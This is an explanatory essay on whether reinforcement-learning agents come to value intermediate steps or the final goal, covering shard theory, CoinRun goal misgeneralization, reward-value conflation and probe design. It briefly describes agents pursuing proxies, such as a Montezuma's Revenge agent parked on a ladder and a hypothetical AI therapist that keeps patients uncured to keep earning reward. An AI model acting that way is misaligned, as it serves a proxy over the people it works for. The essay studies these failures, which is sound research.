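# Whether reinforcement-learning agents value the steps or the goal, and how to test it outside training

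## The question and the terms it needs

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment such as a game and receives a number after each action. An algorithm then adjusts the agent to make actions followed by high numbers more likely. Most tasks take many steps, and the designer usually cares only about the final outcome. An agent that learns the whole sequence may treat the steps as means to that outcome, or it may have come to pursue some of them for their own sake. The difference doesn't show in the training environment, but it matters in a new environment, where the same steps may no longer lead to that outcome.

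An agent that plays Minecraft, a video game in which players dig up raw materials and turn them into tools, raises this question. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) describes how a team at OpenAI first trained a model to imitate about 70,000 hours of online video of people playing. The team then used reinforcement learning to train it to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes of starting in a new world. No player can make that tool directly. Players usually chop trees for logs, saw the logs into planks and sticks, and build a crafting table. They then make a wooden pickaxe, a stone pickaxe, a furnace and an iron pickaxe before collecting the three diamonds the recipe requires. Proficient humans usually need more than twenty minutes to make a diamond pickaxe. The agent made one in 2.5% of its ten-minute games.

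In a successful game, an agent that wants only the pickaxe will chop wood, because it needs sticks and a crafting table, but so will an agent that wants wood and simple tools. David Udell raised this problem in *Team Shard Status Report* (August 2022), a progress note from a small group studying how training rewards shape what agents come to value. Udell observed that the intermediate steps usually lie on the most efficient path to the pickaxe, so ordinary play cannot show whether the agent "terminally values the journey or the destination", where "terminally" means for its own sake. Udell also cited one informal test outside ordinary play, in which the agent received a stack of diamonds at the start and still went off to punch trees.

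### A grid with a key, a door and a gem

A much smaller game makes the terms easier to define. A wall divides a grid of squares into a left room and a right room. The agent starts in the left room and moves one square at a time. There is a key somewhere in the left room, a locked door in the wall, and a gem in the top right corner of the right room. The agent picks up the key by stepping onto it and can't pass through the door without it. The game ends when the agent reaches the gem. Training uses many layouts, all with these features. In the layout used below, the key is four moves from the start, the door is three moves from the key, and the gem is three moves past the door, so the shortest possible game takes ten moves.

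Researchers use grids similar to this one. Farama Foundation's *Door Key*, a standard practice environment, has a key, a locked door and a green goal square. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) built another similar grid for a language model to navigate.

The *reward* is the number the training process gives the agent after an action. Here it is 1 for the move that reaches the gem and 0 for every other move, including the ones that pick up the key and open the door. The *return* is the sum of the rewards still to come. Designers usually *discount* it by multiplying each reward by a factor a little below 1 for every move of delay. With a factor of 0.9, the gem contributes 1 to the return when it is one move away, 0.9 when it is two moves away, and about 0.39 at the start of the game, when it is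 ten moves away. A wasted step sideways and back would add two moves and cut the return at the start to about 0.31. Discounting therefore favours agents that take the shortest route, so the steps a trained agent performs tend to be the ones it needs.

The *policy* is the trained rule that turns what the agent observes into actions. In the systems discussed here it is a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable settings, and training consists of changing the settings. Many training methods also fit a *value function*, or critic, which estimates the return to expect from a given situation. For an agent that plays the grid perfectly, an accurate critic would produce these estimates:

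| Situation | Moves left to the gem | Expected return |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the game | 10 | 0.39 |
| Key just picked up | 6 | 0.59 |
| Standing in the open door | 3 | 0.81 |
| Next to the gem | 1 | 1.00 |

The name "value function" can be misleading, because the critic's output is a forecast of reward and doesn't show what the agent itself would pursue if keys stopped leading to gems. The estimate rises from 0.39 to 0.59 by the time the agent has the key, even though the key never earned any reward. It rises because the agent is closer to the gem.

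The grid is simpler than Minecraft in that it has no *shaped reward*, which is extra reward for intermediate steps. Shaped reward is a common remedy when reward comes only at the end of a long sequence, because an untrained agent may never reach it. The documentation for *Door Key* gives this as the reason that classical methods struggle there. In Minecraft, Baker and colleagues gave their agent an eighth of a point for each of its first eight logs, a full point for a crafting table, and so on up to 8 points for the diamond pickaxe. They also discounted by 0.999 per action, at twenty actions a second. At that rate, a pickaxe finished in the last moment of a ten-minute game adds only about 0.00005 to the return at the start, while a log three seconds away adds about 0.12. The Minecraft agent was therefore rewarded for chopping wood whether or not it went on to make a pickaxe. In the grid,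 any attachment to keys would have to come from their usefulness alone.

Three more terms describe how training and testing can differ. A *proxy* is a feature or event that went together with reward in training but may not elsewhere. In the grid, holding a key is a proxy for reaching the gem, and so is standing in the top right corner. A situation is *off-distribution* if it is unlike the ones the agent trained on. A grid with no door, or with the gem in the left room, is off-distribution, but a new arrangement of the same two rooms is not. A *probe* is an off-distribution situation built so that rival accounts of the agent's values predict different behaviour.

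### Three hypotheses about CoinRun

The Minecraft agent was hard to run and often blundered, so Udell's group turned to CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had already studied a version in which the coin is worth 10, everything else is worth 0, and the coin always sits at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. Udell planned to take a trained CoinRun agent off-distribution and listed what it might turn out to value terminally:

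- *coins only*: it values the coins and nothing else;
- *a few proxies*: it values a small handful of the things that went together with getting coins;
- *all proxies*: it values every such thing.

Udell staked shard theory mostly on the last of these, writing that it would be "very nearly falsified" if the agent valued only coins. Shard theory is the view that training builds many values, or shards, around whatever preceded reward, each active in particular contexts. The entry on *shard theory* at the Alignment Forum, an AI safety research website, defines shards as "contextually activated, behavior-steering computations" inside a neural network. Udell's companion essay, *Shard Theory*, names two competing views. One is that an agent ends up valuing a single proxy, picked more or less at random, and the other is that it always aims at reinforcement itself.

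Aiming at reinforcement differs slightly from valuing only coins. If the designers began reinforcing hat collection instead of coin collection, an agent that aimed at reinforcement and knew of the change would go for hats, while an agent that valued only coins would keep collecting coins. The two agents look alike as long as coins and reinforcement come together.

The word "all" also has to be narrowed before anyone can test the claim. Countless features correlate with reaching a coin, and an experimenter would never think of most of them. Udell's essay limits the claim to proxies that the network can represent and that earn some additional reinforcement, but nobody can list those in advance either. An experimenter can instead pick some plausible proxies and count how many the agent pursues. The all-proxies hypothesis gains support if the agent pursues nearly all of them, and becomes doubtful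 if it pursues only one in ten.

Before Udell wrote, Langosco and colleagues had moved the coin to random places and found that their agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent keeps its skills off-distribution but uses them to pursue something other than what training rewarded. In the comments under the status report, the group agreed that this was the sort of outcome the few-proxies hypothesis describes, and admitted they had given it too little thought when planning. The result is strong evidence against the coins-only hypothesis, at least for agents that have always found the coin in the same place. It doesn't show whether agents value a few proxies or all of them, since running right is compatible with both.

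The same experiments show that a critic's estimates can differ greatly from the behaviour the critic helped to train. The critic gave its highest estimates to positions just left of the end wall. When the researchers made the wall passable, an agent seeking those positions should have stopped at the wall or come back to it, but the policy moved the agent through the wall and onwards all 114 times it got there.

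### Why ordinary play fits every hypothesis

In the key-and-gem grid, agents with different values can behave identically in training, so their behaviour there cannot show which values they have. An agent that values only the gem walks to the key, then to the door, then to the top right corner, where the gem lies, in ten moves. A second agent has no interest in gems and values two proxies, picking up keys and reaching the top right corner. It fetches the key, goes through the door because the corner is on the other side, and reaches the corner in ten moves, where it collects the gem by accident. A third agent values the key, the open door, the right-hand room, the corner and the gem. These all lie on the same route, in that order, so it also takes ten moves. The three agents earn identical rewards, so training does not favour one over another.

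Training rules out some sets of values. An agent that valued only keys would stop after four moves and get no reward, so further training would change it. Any set of values that survives training must lead the agent to the gem. Many sets do, and recording another thousand games in the same kind of layout would not rule any of them out.

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, who try to infer a reward function from observed behaviour, met this problem earlier. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two kinds of unidentifiability. Representational unidentifiability, which they set aside, arises when reward functions differ only superficially. For example, a reward of 2 for the gem instead of 1 changes no decision in any environment. Experimental unidentifiability arises when two reward functions imply the same best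 behaviour in the environments observed so far but not in others, as with the grid agents. Observing the same agent in more environments, chosen for the purpose, can resolve it. If the observer can choose any environment, Amin and Singh's algorithm identifies the reward function to a chosen precision, and the number of environments it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible states.

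This result is encouraging, but Arghal and colleagues point out that it assumes an agent that sees everything, maximises its utility perfectly and generalises perfectly to new environments. A trained neural network may do none of these things. They wrote in 2026 that there was still "no established methodology for reliably attributing goals to agentic systems".

Choosing environments that reveal what an agent values can still help where the guarantee doesn't hold, and experimenters have done this in roughly three ways. One is to *supply the goal early*. If the gem is in the left room, two moves from the start, an agent that values only gems will take it at once, while an agent that values keys has a reason to fetch the key before the game ends. The Minecraft test with the stack of diamonds is another example, although it supplies the last ingredient for the pickaxe rather than the pickaxe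 itself.

Another way is to *make a step useless*, for example by removing the door and leaving the key off the direct path to the gem. The key now opens nothing, so an agent will go out of its way to get it only if it places some value on keys or hasn't noticed the change.

In the remaining design, the agent can collect one object only by delaying its progress towards another. Udell suggested it when a commenter asked how anyone could tell whether an agent values a few proxies or all of them. Suppose the gem is six moves away in an open grid and collecting the key on the way adds four more. The detour lowers the return from 0.59 to 0.39, about a third. Udell argued that an agent that makes the detour must care about the key to some degree, and that an agent that has never come to value keys will not make it. The experimenter can then move the key closer or further off to find the distance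 at which the agent stops making the detour. The few-proxies and all-proxies hypotheses differ only in how many things the agent will make a detour for, so the experimenter has to repeat the procedure for each candidate proxy, such as the key, the door and the corner.

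## What it means for a trained agent to value something for its own sake

An agent that gives up a third of its return to fetch a key seems to care about keys. To decide whether it cares about them for their own sake, an experimenter needs to know what that phrase means for a trained network. The first step is to clarify the word "destination", which has at least three meanings.

### The gem, the reward and the return

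In the key-and-gem grid, the destination could be the gem, the reward signal of 1 that follows when the agent reaches it, or the return.

The object, the signal and the return go together in training, but designers can separate them. Moving the reward to something else, as with the coins and hats, distinguishes an agent that values the object from one that values the signal. A choice between rewards can distinguish valuing the signal from valuing the return. Suppose the agent can have either a reward of 1 on its next move or 0.6 on each of its next three moves. With a discount factor of 0.9, the three smaller rewards give a return of 0.6 + 0.54 + 0.49 = 1.63. An agent that values the return chooses them, while an agent drawn to the largest single reward takes the 1.

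Udell asked whether reinforcement is the Minecraft agent's target or whether its many "in-distribution proxies" are among its terminal goals. The pickaxe doesn't fit clearly on either side of this contrast. It is strictly a proxy, as a log is, because it is an object that came just before a large reward and not the reinforcement itself. But it is also the obvious destination of the journey. An agent that wanted pickaxes and had no interest in wood would therefore support "the destination" on one wording of the question and "the proxies" on the other.

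*Two Notions of a Goal*, a post on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes target states, which an agent's actions aim at, from success metrics, which determine how good a state is. For a reinforcement-learning agent, the reward function provides the success metric, and the learned policy determines the target states. Terminal and instrumental goals are both kinds of target state. Whether an agent wants the key or the gem is therefore a question about its target states, and the reward explains how it acquired them.

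The post argues that reward remains an optimization target in some sense for an agent that never stops learning, because such an agent has to weigh what it already pursues against the chance of discovering something more rewarding. The game-playing agents discussed so far have stopped learning before they are tested, and in most such set-ups the policy doesn't receive the reward as an input. A grid agent of this kind could not detect that the reward had moved, so the sensible reading of its "destination" is the gem.

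### A working definition

An agent *terminally values* X if it gives something up for X when it can tell that X contributes to nothing else it pursues.

*Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes someone who pockets the car keys to drive to a supermarket for chocolate. When the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate there, the shopper takes the keys back out, having wanted them only for what they would lead to. A grid agent that leaves the key alone once the door is gone behaves the same way.

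Yudkowsky makes the distinction exact with a simple decision model. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, and a separate function gives the probability of each outcome for each action. Suppose someone is deciding whether to give their sister penicillin. Her survival has utility 1 and her death 0, and she survives with probability 0.9 if she gets penicillin and 0.3 if she doesn't. Giving penicillin has an expected utility of 0.9, against 0.3 for withholding it. If the person came to believe that penicillin caused the disease, the choice would reverse although the utilities had not changed. Terminal values are in the utility function, whereas instrumental values depend on the probabilities and so should change whenever the agent's beliefs do.

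A thermostat shows why the test must require an agent to give up something it pursues itself. A thermostat set to 20 degrees runs the boiler whenever its sensor reads lower. It will burn fuel all day if someone opens a window in January, and it will keep running the boiler if someone disconnects the radiators, because it doesn't detect whether the boiler still heats the room. But it gives up nothing by doing so, since it pursues only the temperature and the householder pays for the fuel. An agent with a single terminal value may likewise never have an opportunity to pass the test. Passing is evidence of a terminal value, but failing is evidence against one only if the agent had something to trade.

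A collector who pays £300 for a stamp and never sells it may value the stamp for its own sake, or may want the admiration of other collectors, a store of wealth, or a complete set. We could offer the collector a stamp on condition that nobody else ever sees it, or a rare stamp that belongs to no set. Each offer tests one alternative, but the list of alternatives has no natural end. The same is true of an agent that fetches a key in a room with no door. It may value keys, or it may value picking up objects of any kind, and an experimenter who never tries a different object won't find out which. A finding that an agent values something for its own sake is therefore relative to the alternatives that somebody has tested.

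An agent may also fetch a key because it wrongly believes the key is useful. Suppose it trained only on layouts with a locked door, and in a layout without one it fetches the key because it hasn't registered that the door is missing. It gives something up to get a useless object, but it wants the key only as a means. The definition therefore requires that the agent can tell the key is useless. An experimenter can ask a person what they believe, but with a small network has to find some other behaviour that depends on the door. If the agent walks straight through the gap where the door would be when it has no key, it has evidently registered that nothing blocks the way.

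An agent can value something for its own sake without pursuing it in every situation. Yudkowsky points out that someone would refuse to save a sister if saving her caused a black hole to swallow the Earth, and that this doesn't make the sister's life a mere means. Likewise, an agent that ignores a key twenty squares away may still value keys slightly. The definition requires the agent to sacrifice something for what it values, and how much it will sacrifice is a separate measurement.

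### Why a high value estimate shows so little

The critic's estimate rises when the grid agent picks up the key, even though the key earns no reward. A simple rule, which the value function obeys along any fixed route, shows where the estimate comes from:

V(s) = r + γV(s′)

In this rule, s is the current situation, s′ is the next one, r is the reward for the move between them and γ is the discount factor. The expected return just after the agent picks up the key is 0.59, so one move earlier the rule gives 0 + 0.9 × 0.59 = 0.53. Picking up the key earns a reward of 0, so all of the 0.53 comes from the gem's reward, passed back along the route one move at a time.

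*Terminal vs Instrumental*, a short reference entry on LessWrong, describes terminal value as local, meaning that an event has it regardless of what comes later. Instrumental value depends on the event's future, and the entry warns that adding up instrumental values may count the same good several times. In the grid, for example, the critic's estimates at the start, the key, the door and the square next to the gem add up to 2.79, although the game contains a single gem worth 1.

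*Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025), a set of lecture notes, introduces the subject with a more familiar example, chess. The natural reward is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every other position. A player protects the queen only to the extent that it helps to win. An accurate critic's estimate would still drop sharply if the player lost the queen for nothing, because a win would become less likely.

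An observer should therefore expect a high estimate for holding the key whether the agent values keys or only gems. In many systems, the policy alone also chooses the moves, which is why the CoinRun agent could run past the positions its critic rated most highly.

### Mistaking value for reward

If a designer or learning algorithm mistakes a situation's expected return for its reward, the results can be much worse than a little wasted effort. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) introduces the problem with an AI assistant that learns from the choices of its user, Alice. Alice picks vegetables over ice cream, but she would make the same choice whether she preferred the taste or disliked vegetables and ate them for her health. In the first case, the assistant should cook vegetables more often. In the second, it should look for a healthier ice cream.

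Marklund and colleagues built an environment with three states to find out how much damage the confusion can do. The agent spends most of its time in a *common state* with reward 0. Each attempt to move on succeeds with only a small probability ε and takes the agent to an *instrumental goal*, where the reward is −1. The agent can then stay there or move to the *terminal goal*, where it receives a large reward M before returning to the common state. The best policy always tries to move on, while the worst goes to the instrumental goal and stays there, receiving −1 on every step.

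They say that a proxy reward function *conflates* reward and value to degree β if, apart from its scale and zero point, it equals (1 − β) times the true reward plus β times the value function. Here, a state's value is the future reward expected from it in excess of the long-run average. The table gives the results for M = 100, ε = 0.01 and β = 0.05, with the common state's value set to zero.

| State | True reward | Value | Proxy reward |
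|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 97.1 | 3.9 |
| Terminal goal | 100 | 99.0 | 99.95 |

The instrumental goal has nearly the same value as the terminal goal because the reward of 100 is only one step away. Mixing in 5% of that value raises the reward from −1 to 3.9. An agent that keeps moving on needs about 102 steps to complete a cycle, most of them spent waiting, so its average proxy reward is about 1.0 per step. An agent that stays at the instrumental goal gets 3.9 per step. Maximizing the proxy therefore produces the worst policy, with a true average reward of −1, while the best policy earns 0.97. With these numbers, any conflation above about 2% has the same effect. The general theorem is that for any fixed minimum degree of conflation, however small, maximizing the proxy produces the worst policy once M is large enough and ε small enough.

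This confusion can come from a standard way of learning rewards, in which people compare short clips of behaviour and an algorithm finds the reward function that best explains their choices. The algorithm assumes that people judge a clip by the rewards inside it. Van Roy gives the example of a robot looking for treasure on a grid. If neither of two clips reaches the treasure, the algorithm's model implies that a person should be indifferent between them, but a real person prefers the one in which the robot is getting closer. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people judge single moves in this way, the algorithm learns the value function plus a constant, given unlimited data and comparisons that link all the states. In the three-state environment, this produces the worst policy if ε is small, even when M is only slightly above 1.

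They also describe a case from the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. An agent that another team trained on a learned reward function climbed to the top rung and stayed there indefinitely. Their hypothetical example is an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Treatment often begins by asking a patient to resist a compulsion for perhaps a minute, then for longer. A therapist rewarded for each short abstention would earn the most reward by repeating the first exercise forever, because a cured patient leaves.

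In all these cases the mistake is in the reward, and the agent pursues the reward it was given. Udell's question concerns an agent that may come to value keys although nobody rewarded it for them. The arithmetic still applies if "proxy reward" stands for whatever the agent terminally values. It suggests that the harm from valuing a step depends less on how strongly the agent values it than on whether the agent can repeat it. Marklund and colleagues identify two conditions: the agent can't visit the highly rewarding state often, and it can stay in, or keep returning to, a state that has high value but poor reward. If there is only one key, an agent that slightly values picking it up loses at most one detour, but an agent that slightly values each moment of holding it might never touch the gem, because the gem ends the game. Marklund and colleagues' theorem covers only the three-state environment,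 and they expect their definition of conflation to be too strict for real environments.

### Rewards that behave identically everywhere

Designers can reward intermediate steps without changing what the best policy is. Ng, Harada and Russell proved this in 1999 for a technique called *potential-based shaping*. The designer chooses a function Φ, the potential, which assigns a number to every situation. Each move from s to s′ then earns an extra reward:

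F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose that opening the grid's door uses up the key, that Φ is 0.5 whenever the agent holds a key and 0 otherwise, and that there is no discounting (γ = 1). Gaining the key earns 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, carrying it earns 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and using it at the door earns 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. A game in which the agent fetches the key, opens the door and reaches the gem still totals 1. The potential must also be 0 once the game is over, so an agent that reaches the gem with an unused key loses the 0.5 then.

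With the usual discount factor of 0.9, the shaping adds 0.45 when the agent gains the key, subtracts 0.05 for each move the agent carries it, and subtracts 0.5 when the agent uses it. If the agent picks up the key on its fourth move and uses it on its seventh, the extra rewards, discounted back to the fourth move, are 0.45 − 0.045 − 0.0405 − 0.3645 = 0. Every complete route from the start gets the same return with the shaping as without it, so the shaping doesn't change which route is best.

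Under the working definition, an agent that maximizes the shaped reward doesn't value keys, even though its reward makes it look as if it does. In the open grid, the detour for a useless key still lowers the return from 0.59 to 0.39, because shaping changes neither number, so the agent leaves the key alone. A plain bonus of 0.5 for picking up a key, never deducted later, can make the detour the better route. If the agent reaches the key on its fifth move, the bonus adds 0.33 to the detour's return, for a total of 0.72. That agent does value keys, because it gives up some of the return it would get without the bonus to pick up a useless one.

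Shaping also limits what anyone can infer from behaviour. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) recounts the result that two reward functions differing by potential shaping have the same optimal policies for any environment dynamics and any starting state. An observer could watch an optimal agent in any number of new grids and still not know whether its reward function included the extra 0.5 and its repayment. The result covers optimal agents that share one discount factor. Shaping is meant to speed up learning, and an agent that is still learning can behave differently under the two rewards.

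This is an instance of what Amin and Singh call representational unidentifiability. Besides changes of scale, their list includes adding the same constant to every state's reward, which changes no decision, and the degenerate case of equal reward everywhere. An agent with equal reward everywhere is indifferent between all actions, so no behaviour can rule that case out. They don't discuss potential shaping, because they assume that rewards attach to states, whereas a reward for gaining or losing a key attaches to a change from one state to another. Allowing such rewards adds an ambiguity that new environments cannot remove. This matters little here, because if two reward functions lead to the same behaviour everywhere, an agent will make the same choice under either about whether to give something up for a useless key.

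New environments can resolve experimental unidentifiability. Amin and Singh illustrate this with an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may be that only x is rewarding, or that another square y, on a shortest path to x, is also rewarding but less so. Moving the walls distinguishes these possibilities, because the agent's route in a second maze shows that y is rewarding too. A third maze shows roughly how rewarding y is, because the agent prefers y when y is at most four steps away and x is at least eleven. In their simulations on 10-by-10 grids where the largest reward was 10, the best reward estimate from a single maze was wrong by more than 5 for at least one square.

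Rewards for impossible events are another ambiguity that a different environment can resolve. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) lists changes to these rewards among those that leave optimal behaviour unchanged. For example, a reward for walking through walls doesn't affect what an agent does if all walls are solid, but it can matter in an environment with a passable wall.

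An experimenter with complete control over the environment could even measure each value numerically. In Amin and Singh's procedure, the agent chooses between staying in a given state and taking a gamble between the best state and the worst. If it switches to the gamble when the chance of the best state passes 70%, the given state is worth 0.7 on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). Each choice halves the range of possible values, so seven choices narrow it to less than 0.01. The experimenter can test many states at once in a single environment, though few real environments allow such gambles.

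### Whether the network has ends and means at all

The discussion so far assumes that there is some fact about what the agent values, which a sceptic can deny. A policy network need not have one part that stores ends and another that works out means. A table listing the right move for every position would also play the grid perfectly, and it would be odd to ask whether the table wanted the key for its own sake. *Two Notions of a Goal* takes a moderate version of this view, in which the distinction between terminal and instrumental goals applies only to policies organized into ends and means, as when a person reads up on a field in order to prove a conjecture. According to the paper, this plausibly includes humans and excludes fruit flies, which learn from reward but cannot plan.

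A commenter on the *Team Shard Status Report* raised the same doubt about the Minecraft and CoinRun agents. If they are collections of "if a, do b" rules that they keep following when the situation changes, the commenter wrote, observing them would reveal little about shard theory. A reply on behalf of the group said that shard theory also predicts that such agents already contain rudimentary versions of the goal-seeking processes expected in more capable systems, but a prediction doesn't answer the doubt. Yudkowsky, who distinguishes sharply between valuing something for its own sake and valuing it as a means, suspects that even the human brain doesn't keep the two firmly apart.

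The best reply drops the claim about internal structure but still asks what the agent values. The working definition depends on what an agent does and what it can detect, not on where a network might store its ends. Whether a policy fetches a key in a room without a door is a definite fact about it, even if nobody can find a "key value" among its weights. "It wants gems" and "it wants keys and corners" fit the training games equally well but predict different behaviour in that room, which matters to someone about to use the agent in new surroundings. On this view, saying that an agent terminally values keys means that this description predicts its behaviour across many probes better than the alternatives do.

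The sceptic's rules are among those alternatives, and researchers have proposed formal measures that compare a goal-seeking description with a mechanical one on this basis. Suppose an agent meets a hundred doorless layouts in which the key lies off its path. If it fetches the key in three of them, the gem description predicts its behaviour well. If it fetches the key in ninety-seven, at varying distances and from varying directions, and other behaviour shows that it has registered the missing door, the key description predicts its behaviour well. But if it fetches the key only when the key is directly to its left, however long the detour, then the rule "if there is a key on the left, step left" predicts its behaviour better than any account of its values, and the sceptic is right about that agent.

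## Why training might make an agent value the steps, and why it might not

The grid agent gets no reward for picking up keys, so if it comes to value them, that must be a by-product of training. Shard theory explains how this could happen. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner first developed the theory for people, according to *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at Berkeley. For example, seeing a friend smile activates the brain's reward centre. The brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. Over time, these thoughts grow into a lasting influence on the person's decisions.

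Applied to the grid, the argument has four premises:

1. Reinforcement strengthens whatever computation in the network preceded the reward.
2. The agent takes steps such as fetching the key earlier in training, and more often, than it reaches the gem.
3. The strengthened computation becomes a standing motive, which operates even where the step leads nowhere.
4. Later training doesn't remove the motive.

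### One update, and what it credits

The simplest policy-gradient method, called REINFORCE, lets the agent play a game and then changes each of the network's settings, w, once for every move:

Δw = α × G × ∂(log p)/∂w

Here p is the probability the policy assigned to the agent's move, G is the return that followed, and α is the learning rate, which scales the change.

Suppose that whenever an untrained agent sees a key, it steps either towards it or elsewhere. The probability of stepping towards the key is p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)), where w affects only this choice. At w = 0, each option has a probability of 50%, and the derivative of ln p is 1 − p = 0.5. In one lucky game, the agent goes straight to the key, the door and the gem in ten moves. The returns after its four moves towards the key are 0.39, 0.43, 0.48 and 0.53, which total 1.83. With α = 1, a far larger learning rate than anyone would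 use, w rises by 0.5 × 1.83 = 0.91. The agent now steps towards a key 71% of the time, even though the key itself gave no reward.

The same game strengthens the moves towards the gem more. The returns for the last three moves add up to 2.71, so a similar setting for "go to the gem" would rise by 1.36 and its probability to about 80%. The update also doesn't depend on why the agent approached the key. Suppose one computation responds to keys, another looks for whatever would open a route to the gem, and p depends on the sum of their two settings. Both settings then rise by the same amount. Reinforcement therefore favours valuing the steps only if the key-directed computation develops first. That seems likely early in training, because a network can respond to a patch of colour long before it can plan a route.

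If this premise is right, agents that start with different tendencies but get the same rewards should end up with different values. An experimenter could teach one group of agents to approach keys and another to plan routes on a map, then train both groups on the grid. The premise would look doubtful if both groups then made the same detours.

### Why steps might get more credit than the goal

A wandering agent finds the key far more often than it finds the gem. Under REINFORCE, the extra key pickups have no effect, because a game that never reaches the gem has a return of 0 and leaves the policy unchanged. Many methods with a critic replace the return with the change in the critic's forecast, r + γV(s′) − V(s). Suppose that midway through training the critic estimates 0.05 just before the agent picks up the key and 0.20 just after. Picking it up then scores 0 + 0.9 × 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.13,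 so training strengthens the move even in a game where the agent never finds the door.

Psychologists call it secondary reinforcement when something neutral that predicts a reward becomes rewarding itself. Singh, Lewis and colleagues explicitly draw the parallel with value functions in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010).

Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies partly because a proxy can provide a denser signal than the intended objective. They also expect proxies to use features that are simpler or that suit the network's inductive biases, meaning its tendency to learn some patterns more readily than others. In one experiment that shows such a bias, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. The agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, although the training reward had favoured neither colour nor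 shape. Similarly, a key is easier to detect than an open route.

Changing the order of training would test this premise. Some agents could spend the first half of training already holding the key, so that they learn to reach the gem before they ever have to fetch a key. If they later detoured for useless keys as readily as agents that had fetched keys from the start, the timing and frequency of the steps would not explain the agents' attachment to keys.

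### When rewarding the steps earns more

Singh and colleagues asked which reward function a designer, or evolution, should give a learning agent. They defined an agent's fitness as the amount of food it ate in its lifetime, and searched for the reward function that led to the highest fitness.

In their first experiment, the agent lives on a 6-by-6 grid with two boxes. A closed box contains food, but the food escapes unless the agent eats it on the step after opening the box. The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions. The best one rewarded eating but also gave a hungry agent 0.1 or 0.2 for having just opened a box, while every other hungry state scored slightly below zero. This agent ate more than any agent whose reward depended on eating alone. In another version, no food appeared for the first 10,000 of 20,000 steps. The best reward function again favoured opening boxes, so the agent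 practised on empty ones and was ready when the food arrived. Under some other reward functions, agents kept the boxes open even more of the time but neglected to eat.

The second experiment produced a much larger difference. An agent searches three dead-end corridors for a worm that it can't see until it is on the same square. Whenever it eats the worm, a new one appears in one of the other two corridors. The agent plans with a model it learns as it goes. The model is based only on the current view, which doesn't contain everything relevant, so it predicts worms where the agent found them before.

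| Reward function | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Eating only | 1.1 |
| None (random moves) | 60.5 |
| Mostly for doing what it hasn't done recently, plus a little for eating | 408.7 |

Rewarded only for eating, the agent usually got stuck. The bonus for novelty kept it searching despite its faulty model.

These results show that an agent with a short life or a poor model can do better by the true measure when it is rewarded for intermediate steps. They don't show that ordinary training creates such motives, because here the motives came from a deliberate search over reward functions. The results would transfer more directly if the training algorithm played the role of that search and the trained policy kept learning during each game, which the CoinRun agent does not do.

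Singh and colleagues also explain that the advantage would disappear if the agent had a long enough life in an unchanging environment and a learning method sure to find the best policy. A reward for eating would then be enough. They quote Samuelson and Swinkels, who reach a similar conclusion about human preferences. An agent that fully understood the world would leave the most descendants by aiming to do so, but without that understanding "there is evolutionary value in placing utility on intermediate actions". So for a very capable agent, the same argument favours valuing the goal rather than the steps.

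The experiments also weaken the analogy with people. If evolution built rewards for food, sex and play into the human reward system, then people are more like the Minecraft agent, which gets points for logs and crafting tables, than the grid agent, which has a single reward. People's many values are then weak evidence that learning from one reward would produce many values.

### From a stronger computation to a lasting motive

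A computation that training has strengthened might still be a habit, or one part of a plan for reaching the gem. Pope, interviewed by Daniel Filan on the AI safety podcast AXRP, said that people's values influence both which plans come to mind and which plan they prefer. Someone wondering how to get a friend's mother out of a burning building will think of firefighters carrying her to safety, and probably won't think of an explosion that throws her body clear. Filan replied that people also think first of things they have done before or find easy, which has little to do with values. Pope answered that people can partly distinguish their values from familiarity and ease by what others approve of and what they themselves endorse on reflection.

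A grid agent has no such approval or reflection. If "fetch the key" is merely the first plan its network produces, the plan could be a habit rather than a value. The argument depends on the other kind of influence, a preference that leads the agent to choose the key even when it must give something up. The argument would fail if the agent ignored keys once it registered that the door was missing, or fetched them only from positions much like those in training.

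The premise is that later training doesn't change the motive, because almost no prediction error is left to correct once the agent plays well. The critic predicts a return of 0.39 at the start of an episode, and the agent gets 0.39. Valuing keys doesn't lower the return in these layouts, so an early preference for them can persist.

Many training methods also penalize large weights, though, which can slowly remove a computation that isn't useful. And if training moves to rooms without doors, detours for keys may start to lower the agent's return. Singh and colleagues note psychologists' finding that a secondary reinforcer loses its power unless the animal often experiences it together with the original reward. The grid's critic would likewise learn that keys no longer predict reward. An agent that has stopped learning can't make this adjustment, so the premise is most plausible for an agent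 whose training ended while the steps were still useful. To test whether the motive fades in the original layouts, an experimenter could keep training long after the agent plays perfectly and measure its detours for useless keys at intervals. A steady decline would be evidence that training removes the motive even when the reward doesn't require it.

If all four premises hold, the agent should end up with many motives, each tied to particular contexts, as shard theory predicts. If it cares about reward at all, it should usually care less about it than about things in the world.

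### Why the destination might win out

Varied training can make a proxy fail. Suppose a tenth of the training layouts have no door, and fetching the key adds four moves to a six-move route. An agent that always fetches the key gets a return of 0.39 in those layouts instead of 0.59, which lowers its average return across all layouts by about 0.02. The loss is small, but it recurs throughout training and so provides a training signal for changing the agent.

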